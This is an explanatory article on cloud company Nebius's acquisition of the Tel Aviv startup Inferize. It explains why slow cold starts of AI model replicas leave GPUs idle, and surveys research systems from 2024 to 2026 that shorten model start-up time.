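# Nebius's acquisition of the inference startup Inferize

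## The deal in brief, and how AI models are served

Nebius is a Nasdaq-listed cloud company based in Amsterdam that sells computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 October 2026 it announced that it had acquired Inferize, a Tel Aviv startup with 17 employees. Inferize was about ten months old and had not yet launched a commercial product. Nebius did not disclose the price. Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026) put it at $100 million to $130 million, and Orbach's *Nebius acquires 10-month-old stealth AI startup Inferize in $100-150 million deal* (2026) at $100 million to $150 million. Inferize has been developing software to shorten the wait between assigning processors to an AI model and the model's first answer. Nebius will build that software into Token Factory, its service for running AI models for other companies, and Inferize's engineers will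 work on Token Factory.

### Tokens, weights and replicas

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the model's output is useful. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A training run eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the amount varies with their daily routines. Nebius's customers came to it mainly for training, according to LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026), a French article from late October on the company's plans to make inference a bigger part of its business.

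Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, and a long or rare word is often several. Each request involves two jobs, which Nebius calls context and generation. During context, the model processes the prompt and can handle many tokens at once. Generation is slower because the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The serving software keeps intermediate results in a part of memory called the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

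Most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. For every token it generates, a GPU combines the data for that token with the model's weights, layer by layer, then starts again at the first layer for the next token. It therefore needs the weights many times a second. A GPU has its own memory, which delivers data many times faster than the server's main memory or disks. If the weights stayed on a disk, the GPU would spend nearly all its time waiting for them. Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, but that part changes from token to token, so operators normally keep all the weights loaded in GPU memory.

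Memory therefore determines how many GPUs a model needs. When Nebius announced new controls for Token Factory, it gave the example of a model with 70 billion weights running on two H100s, a widely used GPU from the chipmaker Nvidia. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model of that size takes up 140 gigabytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model doesn't fit on one, and two leave about 20 gigabytes for the KV cache and everything else. Storing the weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization, reduces the memory needed. The Next Web's *Nebius paid $643 million for 20 people* described it as letting a model that would normally need four GPUs run on two.

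A replica is one running copy of a model, on however many GPUs it needs. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models, suggests four of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, with 320 gigabytes of memory in total, for the model on its catalogue page *MiniMax-M2.5*. It charges $10 an hour for each running replica. A replica can work on many requests at once, but beyond a limit the operator needs a second one, with its own GPUs and copy of the weights.

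Demand changes too often for operators to add and remove replicas by hand, so they use autoscaling software. The operator sets a minimum and a maximum number of replicas and picks a measurement for the software to track. Google Cloud's *Scale inference nodes by using autoscaling* lists two such measurements, the number of requests waiting for a model and the number arriving per minute. When the figure passes a chosen threshold, the software starts another replica, and when demand falls, it shuts replicas down. Nebius's example has a minimum of two replicas and a maximum of eight. Nebius's *Parameters Description* gives the maximum number of GPUs as GPUs per replica multiplied by maximum replicas. The 70-billion-weight model would use four GPUs at quiet times and up to 16 at busy ones.

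### Renting GPUs and selling tokens

Nebius is a neocloud. Neoclouds build data centres, fill them with GPUs and sell access to AI developers and other businesses (Tech.eu, *Nebius buys US AI inference startup Eigen AI in $643M deal*, 2026). They specialise in AI, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate the cloud market as a whole.

Neoclouds can sell two quite different kinds of service, and Nebius offers both. Developers can train and run models themselves on Nebius's GPU clusters, or they can use Token Factory, which saves them from having to manage GPUs (SiliconANGLE, *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M*, 2026).

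A customer who rents GPUs pays for time, usually by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. The customer decides what to run and pays the same even if the GPUs sit idle, so the neocloud has no direct reason to care about idle time.

In managed inference, the provider loads the model, keeps it running and adds replicas as needed, while the customer only sends requests and typically pays by the token. Nebius's Token Factory is a service of this kind and launched with more than 60 open-source models, whose weights anyone can download (Nebius, 2025). Under per-token pricing, the provider earns nothing from a GPU that generates no tokens but still pays for the chip, the building and much of the electricity. The cost of idle GPUs therefore shifts from the customer to the provider, although a contract with a minimum monthly spend can shift part of it back.

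Roman Chernin, Nebius's co-founder and chief business officer, described what the company sells in an interview reported by Zhang Yaqi in *“AI云新贵”Nebius CEO*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Nebius sells bare hardware by the megawatt to very large companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which supply all their own software. There are perhaps a few dozen such buyers worldwide. It sells a ready-made cloud by the GPU-hour to research teams, which number in the hundreds or thousands. Token Factory is for companies that build products on AI models and don't want to manage GPUs, and Chernin put the number of possible customers in the thousands. The further a product is from bare hardware, the more potential customers it has and the more of the work of keeping GPUs busy falls to Nebius.

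The potential reward is a higher income per GPU. In an Nvidia illustration, an H100-class GPU earns about $18,400 a year when rented at $3 an hour, and about $157,680 when used to sell tokens at $1 per million. Nvidia profits from making GPUs look lucrative, and the second figure rests on generous assumptions. It requires an average of 5,000 tokens a second over the whole year, although the illustration has the GPU producing tokens only 60% of the time. A larger model, a lower price or fewer requests would each reduce the token income, and halving the active time to 30% would halve it. The rental figure corresponds to about 6,100 paid hours, or 70% of the year, and the owner is paid for those hours whether or not the GPU is working.

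Dedicated endpoints fall between the two forms. An endpoint is the address an application sends requests to. Many customers use the same replicas on a shared endpoint, while a dedicated endpoint gives one customer its own replicas, which the provider still operates. Nebius' *Run open models at production scale* recommends dedicated endpoints for steady traffic, custom models and critical workloads. The customer chooses the GPU type, region and autoscaling limits, and pays for running replicas rather than for tokens. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, similarly charges by the token for some models and by the GPU-hour of uptime for its dedicated service.

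The customer again pays for most of the idle time on a dedicated endpoint. Customers could avoid this by shutting the endpoint down overnight. Under Nebius' *billing policy*, an endpoint with no running replicas costs nothing, but nobody can use it either. Its GPUs also return to a shared pool as soon as it stops, and according to Nebius' *Capacity, availability, and service guarantees*, a restart may take much longer than the first deployment when demand is high. Cautious customers therefore have a good reason to keep unneeded replicas running.

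Nebius guarantees the minimum number of replicas while an endpoint is active, but any replicas above that depend on how many GPUs are free in the shared pool at that moment. Nebius pays for spare GPUs that earn nothing, but if it keeps only a few free, some customers will be unable to scale up when they most want to.

### From one request to too many

The financial technology company Revolut uses Token Factory for, among other things, a support-chat system, which Nebius says handles up to 1.2 million tickets a month. In a chat like this, the company's application combines the user's question with instructions and perhaps the earlier conversation, then sends the text over the internet with the name of the model and a secret key that identifies the account. Sample code in Nebius' *Enterprise inference for open-source AI* does this in about a dozen lines. For a dedicated endpoint, a routing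 key directs the request to the customer's own replicas.

The service checks the key and passes the request to a replica. Software there splits the text into tokens, and the model processes the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The delay up to this point is the time to first token, which Nebius reports to customers as a performance measure. The model then generates the remaining tokens. The service turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the application, often piece by piece so the user can start reading before the answer is complete.

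On a token-priced service, the last step is to count the tokens. Providers commonly charge different rates for input and output tokens. DigitalOcean, for example, lists o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would cost 0.44 cents. Because each request brings in so little, a provider needs a great many of them to pay for a GPU.

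Requests do not arrive evenly. A monthly total of 1.2 million support tickets averages 28 a minute, but a failed payment system could bring thousands of worried users into the chat within a few minutes. *Inference Platforms* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, mentions the surges that hit image generators when a new style goes viral.

Suppose an endpoint has two replicas that can each complete two requests a second. As long as no more than four requests arrive per second, answers come promptly. If the rate rises to five, the queue grows by one request each second, and users whose requests are queued see a longer time to first token. The autoscaling software detects the queue and starts a third replica. The pool has two free GPUs, which the endpoint gets immediately, but the new replica can't answer requests until it finishes its cold start, the steps between receiving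 GPUs and giving a first answer.

If the cold start takes five minutes, 300 requests are waiting when it ends. The three replicas can then complete six requests a second, so a user who joins the queue at that moment waits 50 seconds before the model starts on their request. The queue shrinks by one request a second and takes another five minutes to clear. During the cold start, the two new GPUs cost as much as the working ones but serve no requests. Real services may shorten the queue by refusing requests, but the refused users get no answer.

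With a ten-second cold start, the same rush would leave ten requests in the queue. The last would wait less than two seconds, and the queue would clear ten seconds later.

An operator that can't avoid the slow start can also run the third replica all day, so that the rush causes no queue. For the rest of the day, though, the endpoint has two more GPUs than its traffic requires. A provider with many models and customers may need a lot of this spare capacity. "Keeping spare GPUs running is the price of being ready for demand," Inferize's chief executive, Guy Bortnikov, said when Nebius announced the purchase, as both Globes and Orbach reported.

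Inferize's software is supposed to lower that price. In its press release, *Nebius acquires Inferize to strengthen Nebius Token Factory's production inference stack* (2026), Nebius said the technology would improve "token economics and capacity utilization", meaning that the same GPUs would produce more tokens to sell. But any provider can already buy spare GPUs, and Nebius has its own engineers who could work on the delay. Why would Nebius pay about $100 million or more for software that starts models faster?

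## Why starting a model leaves GPUs idle

A slow start wastes both the new replica's GPUs and the spare GPUs that operators keep because new replicas take so long to start. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (Liu and Hu, 2026) puts a new replica's startup time at two to ten minutes on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. An ordinary web program starts in seconds.

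### From free GPUs to the first answer

The autoscaling software first has to find a server with enough free GPUs. This is quick if there is one. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed the step at about a second on a Kubernetes server with room to spare. If there isn't one, the new replica has to wait until another replica shuts down. Large models make the search harder, because a model that needs eight GPUs normally needs them all in the same server.

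The server then fetches and starts a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it depends on. Some operators put the model's weights in the same package. When Kliukovkin tested this, the first answer took 24.5 seconds with a 2 GB package, 72.4 seconds at 14 GB and 573 seconds at 140 GB. With the package already on the server, the start took about 11 seconds at every size, so nearly all of the 573 seconds went to delivery. The tests ran without a GPU and used a tiny model padded with filler data, so they left out most of the work of preparing a real large model.

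At best, the time to fetch the weights is their size divided by the speed of the slowest link on the way to the GPU. A 70-billion-weight model of 140 GB takes 140 seconds to fetch at 1 GB per second and 14 seconds at 10 GB per second. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is 1,000 GB and takes 100 seconds even at 10 GB per second. Kliukovkin's network carried about 0.5 GB per second, so fetching 140 GB would take 270 seconds. The actual start took about twice as long, largely because the server also had to decompress the package and write it to disk.

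Once the files are on the server, the inference engine, the program that runs the model, starts. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how long this took with vLLM, a popular open-source engine, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The weights were on the server's own disk, but the server had never run the model before. The whole start took 74.3 seconds, and getting the engine itself running took about the first 25. vLLM loads a large set of software libraries, then starts a second process and loads the same libraries again, which alone takes almost six seconds. It also spends about nine seconds inspecting the model to determine which architecture to build.

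If a model spans several GPUs, the engine runs a separate process for each and links them, because the GPUs have to exchange partial results for every token. Measurements usually combine this step with other preparation. Kim and colleagues found that starting the processes, loading the libraries and setting up the GPU and its communication software took 22.3 seconds in SGLang and 32.5 seconds in TensorRT-LLM, two other engines, for the same small model. Engines also do much of this work in sequence. According to *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026), vLLM's front-end process finishes its preparation before it starts a core process, which finishes its own before it starts the processes that control the GPUs.

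The engine then builds the model's layers in GPU memory and copies the weights into them. This took 6.9 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, or 9% of the startup time. The final transfer of the model's 15 GB of weights, from the server's main memory to the GPU, takes 0.6 seconds at the 25 GB per second that the test machine achieved.

Loading can be much slower than the hardware allows, though. Yuan and colleagues found that vLLM took 58 seconds to build and load Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights take up about 60 GB at 16 bits each. Storage could deliver 50 GB per second in their test servers with Nvidia H20 GPUs and 20 GB per second in those with L40s, so reading the weights should have taken three seconds at most. vLLM was reading them as many separate blocks, one after another, and the blocks' irregular sizes were a poor fit for the storage.

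After loading the weights, the engine compiles the model. Developers write models in Python, which runs slowly, so the engine translates the model into code for the particular GPU and merges operations where it can. This was the longest stage for Qwen2.5-7B, at 24.4 seconds. vLLM saves the compiled code on the server's disk for next time. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports that compilation on an H100 took 11 to 21 seconds without a saved copy and 3 to 6 seconds with one, depending on the model.

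The engine then reserves memory for the KV cache. To work out how much is available, it runs the model once on dummy data, at the largest load it expects to handle, and reserves nearly all the memory left over. Kim and colleagues measured 12.6 seconds for this stage, while Kabakibo and colleagues measured less than one second on an H100 with compilation switched off. Much of the gap probably comes from the dummy run, which is the first time the model runs and triggers the compilation of further GPU code.

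The engine also records CUDA graphs, which are saved sequences of GPU operations (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs). Generating a token involves many small operations, and the server's main processor, the CPU, can take up much of the time sending them to the GPU one by one. With a recorded graph, the CPU can start the whole sequence with a single command. The engine needs a separate recording for each number of requests it might process together. Kabakibo and colleagues found that three recordings took 0.33 seconds and 60 took 1.8 seconds for Llama 2 7B on an H100.

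Recording can also take up most of the startup time. In *Foundry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and recorded 512 graphs. Preparation took 650 seconds, not counting the time to start the program or load the weights. Without graphs it took 62 seconds, so recording accounted for almost ten minutes. This is an extreme case. The same model with 8-bit weights needed only about 140 seconds, because it could use faster GPU code. An operator can skip the graphs, but the model then generates every token more slowly.

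Finally, the replica answers a test request and joins the service. The test matters because a container can be marked ready before its weights have arrived. Kliukovkin tried software that fetches files only when a program first reads them. A container with 14 GB of model files first responded after 17 seconds, but reading all the files took another 105 seconds, longer than ordinary delivery.

The total startup time depends heavily on what the server has kept from earlier runs. Kabakibo and colleagues started Llama 3.2-3B in 20 seconds on an H100, with the weights in main memory and the compiled code saved. Kim and colleagues measured 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1.3 to 14 billion weights on servers that had never run them. A rush of requests tends to cause this slower kind of start, because the extra replicas often go to servers that have never run the model. Larger models also take longer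 to start. Yuan and colleagues measured around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds at about 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion.

The GPU waits for the CPU during most of these stages. Kabakibo and colleagues found that at least one CPU core was fully busy at any moment of a vLLM start, and rarely more than two were. When they replaced the H100 with an L40S, a much less powerful GPU, most stages took about the same time, and only recording CUDA graphs was noticeably slower. A more expensive GPU therefore does little to shorten the start, and each minute of waiting costs more.

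### How much spare capacity a slow start requires

Suppose that demand rises steadily, by g requests per second every second. A new replica takes T seconds to start and can then serve μ requests per second. By the time a replica ordered now is ready, demand has grown by gT requests per second. Replicas that are already running have to absorb that growth if nobody is to wait, and it takes gT/μ of them to do it. The spare capacity, S, is therefore:

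S = gT/μ

If a service's demand grows by 0.5 requests per second every second, and each replica takes 300 seconds to start, demand grows by 150 requests per second during one cold start. With replicas that each serve 10 requests per second and use eight GPUs, the service needs 15 spare replicas, or 120 GPUs. If a start takes 30 seconds, it needs two spare replicas (1.5 rounded up), or 16 GPUs.

The operator pays for 120 idle GPUs both before and during the rise in demand. Beforehand, the 15 spare replicas are loaded but idle. As demand grows, they start serving requests, and the autoscaling software launches replacements to restore the reserve. After five minutes, all the original spares are busy, but the 15 replacements are still in their cold start, costing money without serving anyone.

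Forecasting lets an operator keep fewer replicas in reserve when demand is low, but it doesn't eliminate the need for spare capacity. Liu and Hu tested autoscaling software that estimates how fast demand is rising, multiplies that by the time a replica takes to start, and adds replicas for the demand it expects. Their simulation used request patterns from an Alibaba service and assumed that a replica takes 180 seconds to start. When the software responded only to current demand, 20.9% of requests waited more than two seconds for their first token. Forecasting cut this to 1.4% but raised the average number of replicas from 4.8 to 9.9. With a fixed set of eight replicas, only 0.2% of requests waited that long, but an operator would have had to know the demand in advance to choose eight.

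The formula applies only when demand rises smoothly, but real demand also jumps. If 150 requests per second arrive all at once, the service needs 15 more replicas immediately, whether a start takes 300 seconds or 30. A faster start shortens users' wait but doesn't eliminate it. In public records of requests to AI services, Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks between 2 and 20 times the average.

Queueing adds to the requirement. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a replica running at its full rate of μ builds up a queue whenever several arrive close together. Operators leave some slack to prevent this. μ also varies with prompt length, because longer prompts take more work and more KV cache. In another of Liu and Hu's simulations, four replicas received a constant eight requests per second. When the prompts grew from 128 to 4,096 tokens, the 95th-percentile time to first token rose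 from 40 to 693 milliseconds.

When a server fails, its replicas disappear at once, and their replacements need the full start time. A service that can't tolerate that gap needs at least one spare replica, even when demand is flat and g is zero.

The formula also assumes that GPUs are available. If the shared pool is empty, a 30-second start is no better than a five-minute one, because neither can begin. Even with enough GPUs, T can rise just when an operator needs many replicas. Yuan and colleagues started up to eight replicas of Qwen3-30B-A3B at once on one server, and each additional replica lengthened the start, mainly because the processes competed for storage and memory while loading their libraries.

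### Model updates and rarely used models

Cold starts tie up GPUs even when demand is steady. Yuan and colleagues point out that a developer who changes a model's weights, or the way the model is split across GPUs, has to load the whole model again. Globes also cited updates as a reason for companies to hold extra GPUs. To keep the service running, the operator starts each new replica before shutting down an old one. If each replica uses eight GPUs and takes five minutes to start, replacing 15 of them one at a time takes 75 minutes. Eight extra GPUs spend that time preparing a model, which uses 10 GPU-hours per update. A 30-second start would reduce that to one GPU-hour.

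For a rarely used model, the operator must either keep GPUs idle or make the next user wait through a full cold start. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) studied about 1,000 little-used services on about 4,000 H20 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Services that held about 3,000 of these GPUs received no real requests in either of the two weeks studied. The company keeps these services in place so that it can return to an earlier version or run later tests. A four-minute start would hardly matter for a model that nobody calls, so slow starts can't explain most of this idleness.

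They matter much more for the other services. The team used a week of requests to services on 1,100 GPUs to simulate each service releasing its GPUs after a quiet spell and taking them back when the next request arrived. The table shows how much GPU time the services could have released while still meeting a given standard for their users.

| Standard for users | 5-second restart | 60-second restart | 240-second restart |
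|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of requests wait for a restart, and at most 0.5% wait over 90 seconds | 47.7% | 42.5% | 7.8% |
| The average time to first token rises by less than 2 seconds | 46.5% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| At most 1% of requests wait for a restart | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Four minutes is a realistic start time for a large model, since the open model GLM-5.2 took 244 to 277 seconds to start on eight H20s in the team's tests. Under the loosest of these standards, cutting the restart from 240 seconds to five raises the number of GPUs that can be released from about 86 of the 1,100 to about 525. Cutting it to a minute achieves most of that gain. A service that promises a low average delay needs a restart of a few seconds, and one that lets hardly any user wait gains little however short the restart is.

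These shares are upper limits because the team chose the best length of idle period for each service in hindsight and assumed that other work could use the released GPUs wherever they were. It also picked services with very little traffic, so the results don't apply to busy models.

### Idle GPUs and inefficient ones

Larger clusters also appear to have a lot of unused capacity. According to *Valve* (2026), operators of user-facing services reserve enough GPUs for peak demand because they have promised quick answers, which leaves average utilization low. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs where requests on weekday nights fall to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilization falls only from 74.8% to 61.4%, and power use stays at 80%.

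Those GPUs may look busier at night than they are. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests on Blackwell GPUs, a recent Nvidia generation, in which raising the load from one request per second to 16 increased output from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second but power only from 662 to 802 watts. At the lightest load, the hardware used more than 80% as much power as at the heaviest, but produced only about a quarter as much output. The platform's night-time figures are consistent with a fleet that keeps most of its replicas running with few requests each, although longer requests or other night-time work could also explain part of them.

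Utilization percentages are also hard to interpret because studies measure different things. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that one common measure tracks activity in the chip's processing units, not the amount of useful arithmetic. *Harvest* (2026) instead cites memory use over two weeks in a major cloud provider's inference cluster, where GPUs used 43% of their memory on average and half of the readings were below 29%. Memory use is a poor guide to idle time because a loaded model takes up the same space whether it has a thousand users or none, and an engine like vLLM reserves most of the remaining memory for the KV cache before the first request arrives.

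These averages don't separate GPUs that are waiting for a model or held in reserve from GPUs that are running a model inefficiently. Faster starts can reduce only the waiting and the reserve. *Herschel* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 service that was handling requests on four accelerators, chips that do the same job as GPUs. The accelerators were idle for 13.8 seconds of a 25-second window because another part of the engine was slow to send them commands. A faster cold start would not have recovered any of that time, because the model was already loaded.

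## How engineers cut start-up time, 2024 to 2026

Researchers at universities and cloud companies have published many ways to shorten a cold start, and some have released their code. The first systems for large language models loaded the weights faster. Some later ones also shortened the engine's preparation, while others avoided most cold starts by letting models share GPUs. Inferize has not published a description of its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles any of these.

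### Keeping the weights on the server

GPU servers have a lot of storage that inference services barely use. In *ServerlessLLM*, Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024) noted that a server with eight GPUs can have up to 4 TB of main memory and 64 TB of fast solid-state disks (SSDs), enough for copies of many models. Their system keeps model weights there so that a new replica doesn't have to fetch them over the network. It is meant for serverless inference, in which customers pay only for use and the provider gives a model GPUs only when requests arrive, so cold starts are frequent.

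A nearby copy of the weights doesn't help much if the loading software is slower than the disks. PyTorch, a standard library for building and running models, reads the weights one tensor (a block of numbers, such as part of a layer) at a time, putting each in main memory and then copying it to the GPU. ServerlessLLM converts every model once, in advance, into a format that is faster to read. It stores all the weights for one GPU in a continuous sequence, and a separate index lists where each tensor begins.

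When a replica starts, several threads read this file in 16 MB chunks. They bypass the operating system's file cache and put the data in main memory that the GPU can copy from directly. While one chunk moves to the GPU, the next is being read from disk. Meanwhile, the inference engine sets up the model and uses the index to work out where each tensor will be in GPU memory.

The team tested loading on a server with eight Nvidia A5000 GPUs and SSDs that deliver 12 GB per second. ServerlessLLM loaded models 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than PyTorch and Safetensors, a widely used file format for weights. The largest gain was with LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, which PyTorch took 84 seconds to load into eight GPUs. An 8.2-fold gain cuts that to about ten seconds, roughly the time the SSDs need to deliver the model's 130 GB. Reading with several threads made loading 2.3 times faster, and bypassing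 the file cache made it 2.1 times faster. Three smaller changes each made it 1.2 to 1.5 times faster.

A local copy of the weights is useful only if the new replica starts on a server that has one. ServerlessLLM estimates the loading time on each server as q + n/b, where q is the wait for earlier loads to finish, n is the size of the weights and b is the speed of the slowest link they cross. If the best server is busy with another model, the software can move that model to another server without stopping it. That server loads the model, receives the tokens of the unfinished answers and recomputes the KV cache from them. The tokens take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes, while the KV cache can take up gigabytes.

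On four servers with four A40 GPUs each, ServerlessLLM started OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, in 0.8 seconds on average. Ray Serve, a common serving system, took 12.1 seconds, and a version of it that kept weights on local SSDs took 8.2. For the larger OPT-30B, the three systems took 7.5, 213 and 199 seconds, respectively. The slow results probably include a lot of queueing for GPUs, which slow loading makes worse. With one GPU per server, ServerlessLLM kept the delay to four seconds, while Ray Serve with local weights needed four per server to reach 12 seconds.

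### Copying from GPUs that already run the model

Main memory is much faster than SSDs but also much smaller, so it often lacks the copy of the model that a new replica needs. In *BLITZSCALE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replayed a record of real requests with ServerlessLLM and found that the copy was not in main memory for 20% to 46% of starts. Many of these misses occurred when several replicas had to start at once, as happens when requests surge.

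BlitzScale instead copies the weights from GPUs that are already running the model. Large GPU clusters have fast networks between servers, often 100 to 400 gigabits (12.5 to 50 GB) per second, and serving requests doesn't use all of that capacity. Even at the highest load the team's clusters could handle, more than 40% of it was free.

To start several replicas, BlitzScale sends the weights along a chain of servers. The source sends the first layer to server 1, which passes it on to server 2 while receiving the second layer. All the links transfer data at the same time, so starting five replicas takes hardly longer than starting one. If no replica is running, the chain starts from a copy in main memory. The cluster needs only one such copy of each model, while ServerlessLLM may end up with a copy on every server that has run the model.

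A new BlitzScale replica also starts processing requests before all its weights have arrived. Suppose a model has seven layers that each take one unit of time, so the existing replica completes one request every seven units. Once the new replica has the first layer, it can run that layer for each request and send the intermediate result to the existing replica, which runs the other six. Requests now finish every six units. The new replica can take on more of the work with each layer it loads, and throughput has doubled by the time half the layers are loaded.

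The BlitzScale tests used 32 Nvidia A800 GPUs in one cluster and 16 A100s in another, with networks of 100 gigabits per second and models of 8, 24 and 72 billion weights. Users waited 47% to 75% less for their first token with BlitzScale than with ServerlessLLM. Part of this improvement came from avoiding slow SSDs. In one test, it fell from 75% to 21% when compared with a version of ServerlessLLM that always had the weights in main memory. For the 24-billion-weight model, BlitzScale met the same latency standard as a system with enough GPUs for peak demand, and used about half as much GPU time.

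The fast starts also depend on the serving engine. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own in Rust and C++, and every start-up step except loading took negligible time. An operator who combined the same copying method with an ordinary vLLM start would still wait for libraries and compilation.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *λScale*, found another way to copy weights and serve requests at the same time. λScale cuts the weights into blocks, and each server passes on the blocks it has received. With b blocks and N servers, including the source, copying takes this many steps:

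b + ⌈log₂ N⌉ − 1

Sixteen blocks need 16 steps to reach one new server and only 18 to reach seven.

If two servers already have the model, λScale starts one group of new servers with the first half of the model's blocks and another group with the second half. Midway through the transfer, a server from each group can form a pair that together holds the whole model. One processes the early layers and sends its results to the other, which processes the rest. Once both have all the blocks, they separate and work as full replicas.

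The team tested λScale on up to 24 Nvidia H800 GPUs with a 400-gigabit-per-second network. λScale copied a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model across eight servers in less than a second. When the team replayed 30 minutes of requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, the 90th-percentile time to first token was 2.4 to 5 times shorter than with the rival systems. λScale also used up to 31.3% less GPU time than ServerlessLLM, and up to 18% less than two other systems that copied weights over the network.

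Yu and colleagues also simulated a system that loads models instantly. λScale's use of GPU time was within 4.3% to 18.6% of that ideal. In a busy service with a fast network, faster loading would therefore have saved little more GPU time. *FaaScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same core idea under a new name.

BlitzScale's developers object that λScale loses throughput while its servers hold only parts of the model. λScale's developers reply that BlitzScale mainly suits services that process prompts and generate answers on separate GPUs, although it also works without that separation. Neither team tested its system against the other's.

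### Splitting one start across several servers

Servers with faster networks cost more. *HydraServe*, a 2026 paper from Peking University and Alibaba, compares Amazon servers that use Nvidia's L40S GPU. A single-GPU server with up to 20 gigabits per second of network bandwidth costs $1.86 an hour. A server with eight of these GPUs and 400 gigabits per second costs $3.77 per GPU per hour, though it also has more memory and processing power. A provider that wants to serve rarely used models cheaply has good reason to choose the single-GPU server.

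On such servers, fetching the weights takes up most of the start-up time. Llama2-7B took more than 40 seconds to produce its first token on Alibaba's public serverless platform with an Nvidia A10 GPU, including 24.5 seconds to fetch the weights and 8.5 to create the container. Local copies and copying between GPUs also help little with rarely used models, because often no nearby server has the weights.

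HydraServe uses several servers to start a model that needs only one. With four servers, each fetches a quarter of the layers, so together they have four times the network speed of one. They process the first request in sequence, each sending its intermediate results, about 8 KB per token for Llama2-7B, to the next. In the background, they keep fetching the layers they lack. If demand is low, one server completes its copy, takes over the KV cache and releases the others. All four can become full replicas if demand is high.

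The software also runs several steps at once that normally happen in sequence. A program on the server starts fetching weights before the container exists. Inside the container, the engine prepares the GPU first, so that the weights can move into its memory while the CPU loads the libraries. In a technique called weight streaming, each tensor goes to the GPU as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the file.

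An earlier version of the paper, Lou, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Swift Serverless LLM Cold Starts with ParaServe*, gives a formula for the result. Without queueing and the processing of the first prompt, a start takes:

max( c + u + max( M/(s·p), l ), M/(s·b) )

Here c is the time to create the container, u the time to prepare the GPU, and l the time to load the libraries. M is the size of the weights, s the number of servers, b each server's network speed, and p the speed of the link from main memory to the GPU. The larger of the two main terms sets the total, because the server fetches the weights while it does everything else. Adding servers shortens only the terms that contain M.

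On Alibaba's platform, creating the container, preparing the GPU and loading the libraries took 12.7 seconds in total. A second server would cut the fetch from 24.5 to about 12.3 seconds, slightly less than those steps take. By this formula, a third and fourth server would save almost no time for Llama2-7B unless the network was slower than usual. Lou and colleagues set the maximum at four servers because larger groups gained little.

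HydraServe started models 1.7 to 4.7 times faster than the systems the team compared it with, on A10 and V100 servers with mostly 16-gigabit networks. The largest gains were 4.7 times over vLLM and 3.1 times over ServerlessLLM, although the test servers lacked the fast SSDs that ServerlessLLM relies on. In Alibaba's production environment, starts became 2.6 times faster on average. The main tests used models of only 7 and 13 billion weights, and the team switched off CUDA graphs in all the systems, which removes a start-up stage that can take minutes with a larger model.

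### Saving prepared state

Compiling a model, measuring free memory and recording CUDA graphs produce much the same result each time unless the model, software or GPU type changes. An engine can therefore do this work once and save the result, as vLLM does with compiled code.

Medusa, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, extends the idea to CUDA graphs and KV cache set-up. According to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), Medusa prepares both before any request arrives, and a new replica restores them from storage. The engine can then skip the dummy run and the recording. A graph contains memory addresses that can change from one start to the next, so the software has to update them when it restores the graph.

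The possible time saving depends on the model. On Alibaba's platform, the stage that loads Llama2-7B into the GPU and sets up its graphs and KV cache took 6.9 seconds. Lou and colleagues judge that methods like Medusa have largely removed the set-up, leaving about two seconds to move the weights. The saving could be much larger for Qwen3-235B-A22B, because recording its graphs took almost ten minutes in tests by Liu and colleagues. Their system, Foundry, restores graphs from saved templates, and even an imperfect restore could save minutes.

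Other systems speed up different parts of start-up. Tidal, also from 2025, keeps templates of the GPU's software state so that GPU code loads faster when the first prompt arrives, according to *Tangram* (2025). *Tangram* presents a system that reuses GPU memory to load weights faster.

Snapshot software saves a whole program by pausing a replica that has finished starting and copying its memory to a file. It later restores the memory on the same server or a similar one, and the program continues from where it stopped. CRIU, an open-source tool, does this for ordinary Linux programs. GPU programs also need CUDA checkpointing, which saves and restores the state in the GPU. Zhang and colleagues rely on such methods to keep the engine's own start-up short.

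A full snapshot can be as slow to move as the model itself because it includes the weights. An operator who stores one remotely still has to fetch 140 GB for a 70-billion-weight model. Fu and colleagues considered using snapshots to move a running model between servers but rejected them because creating and transferring one took tens of seconds or minutes. For a cold start, the operator can create the snapshot in advance, so only the transfer and restore add to the start-up time. A 2024 system called gCROP restores GPU memory on demand, so a program can resume before its whole snapshot has loaded.

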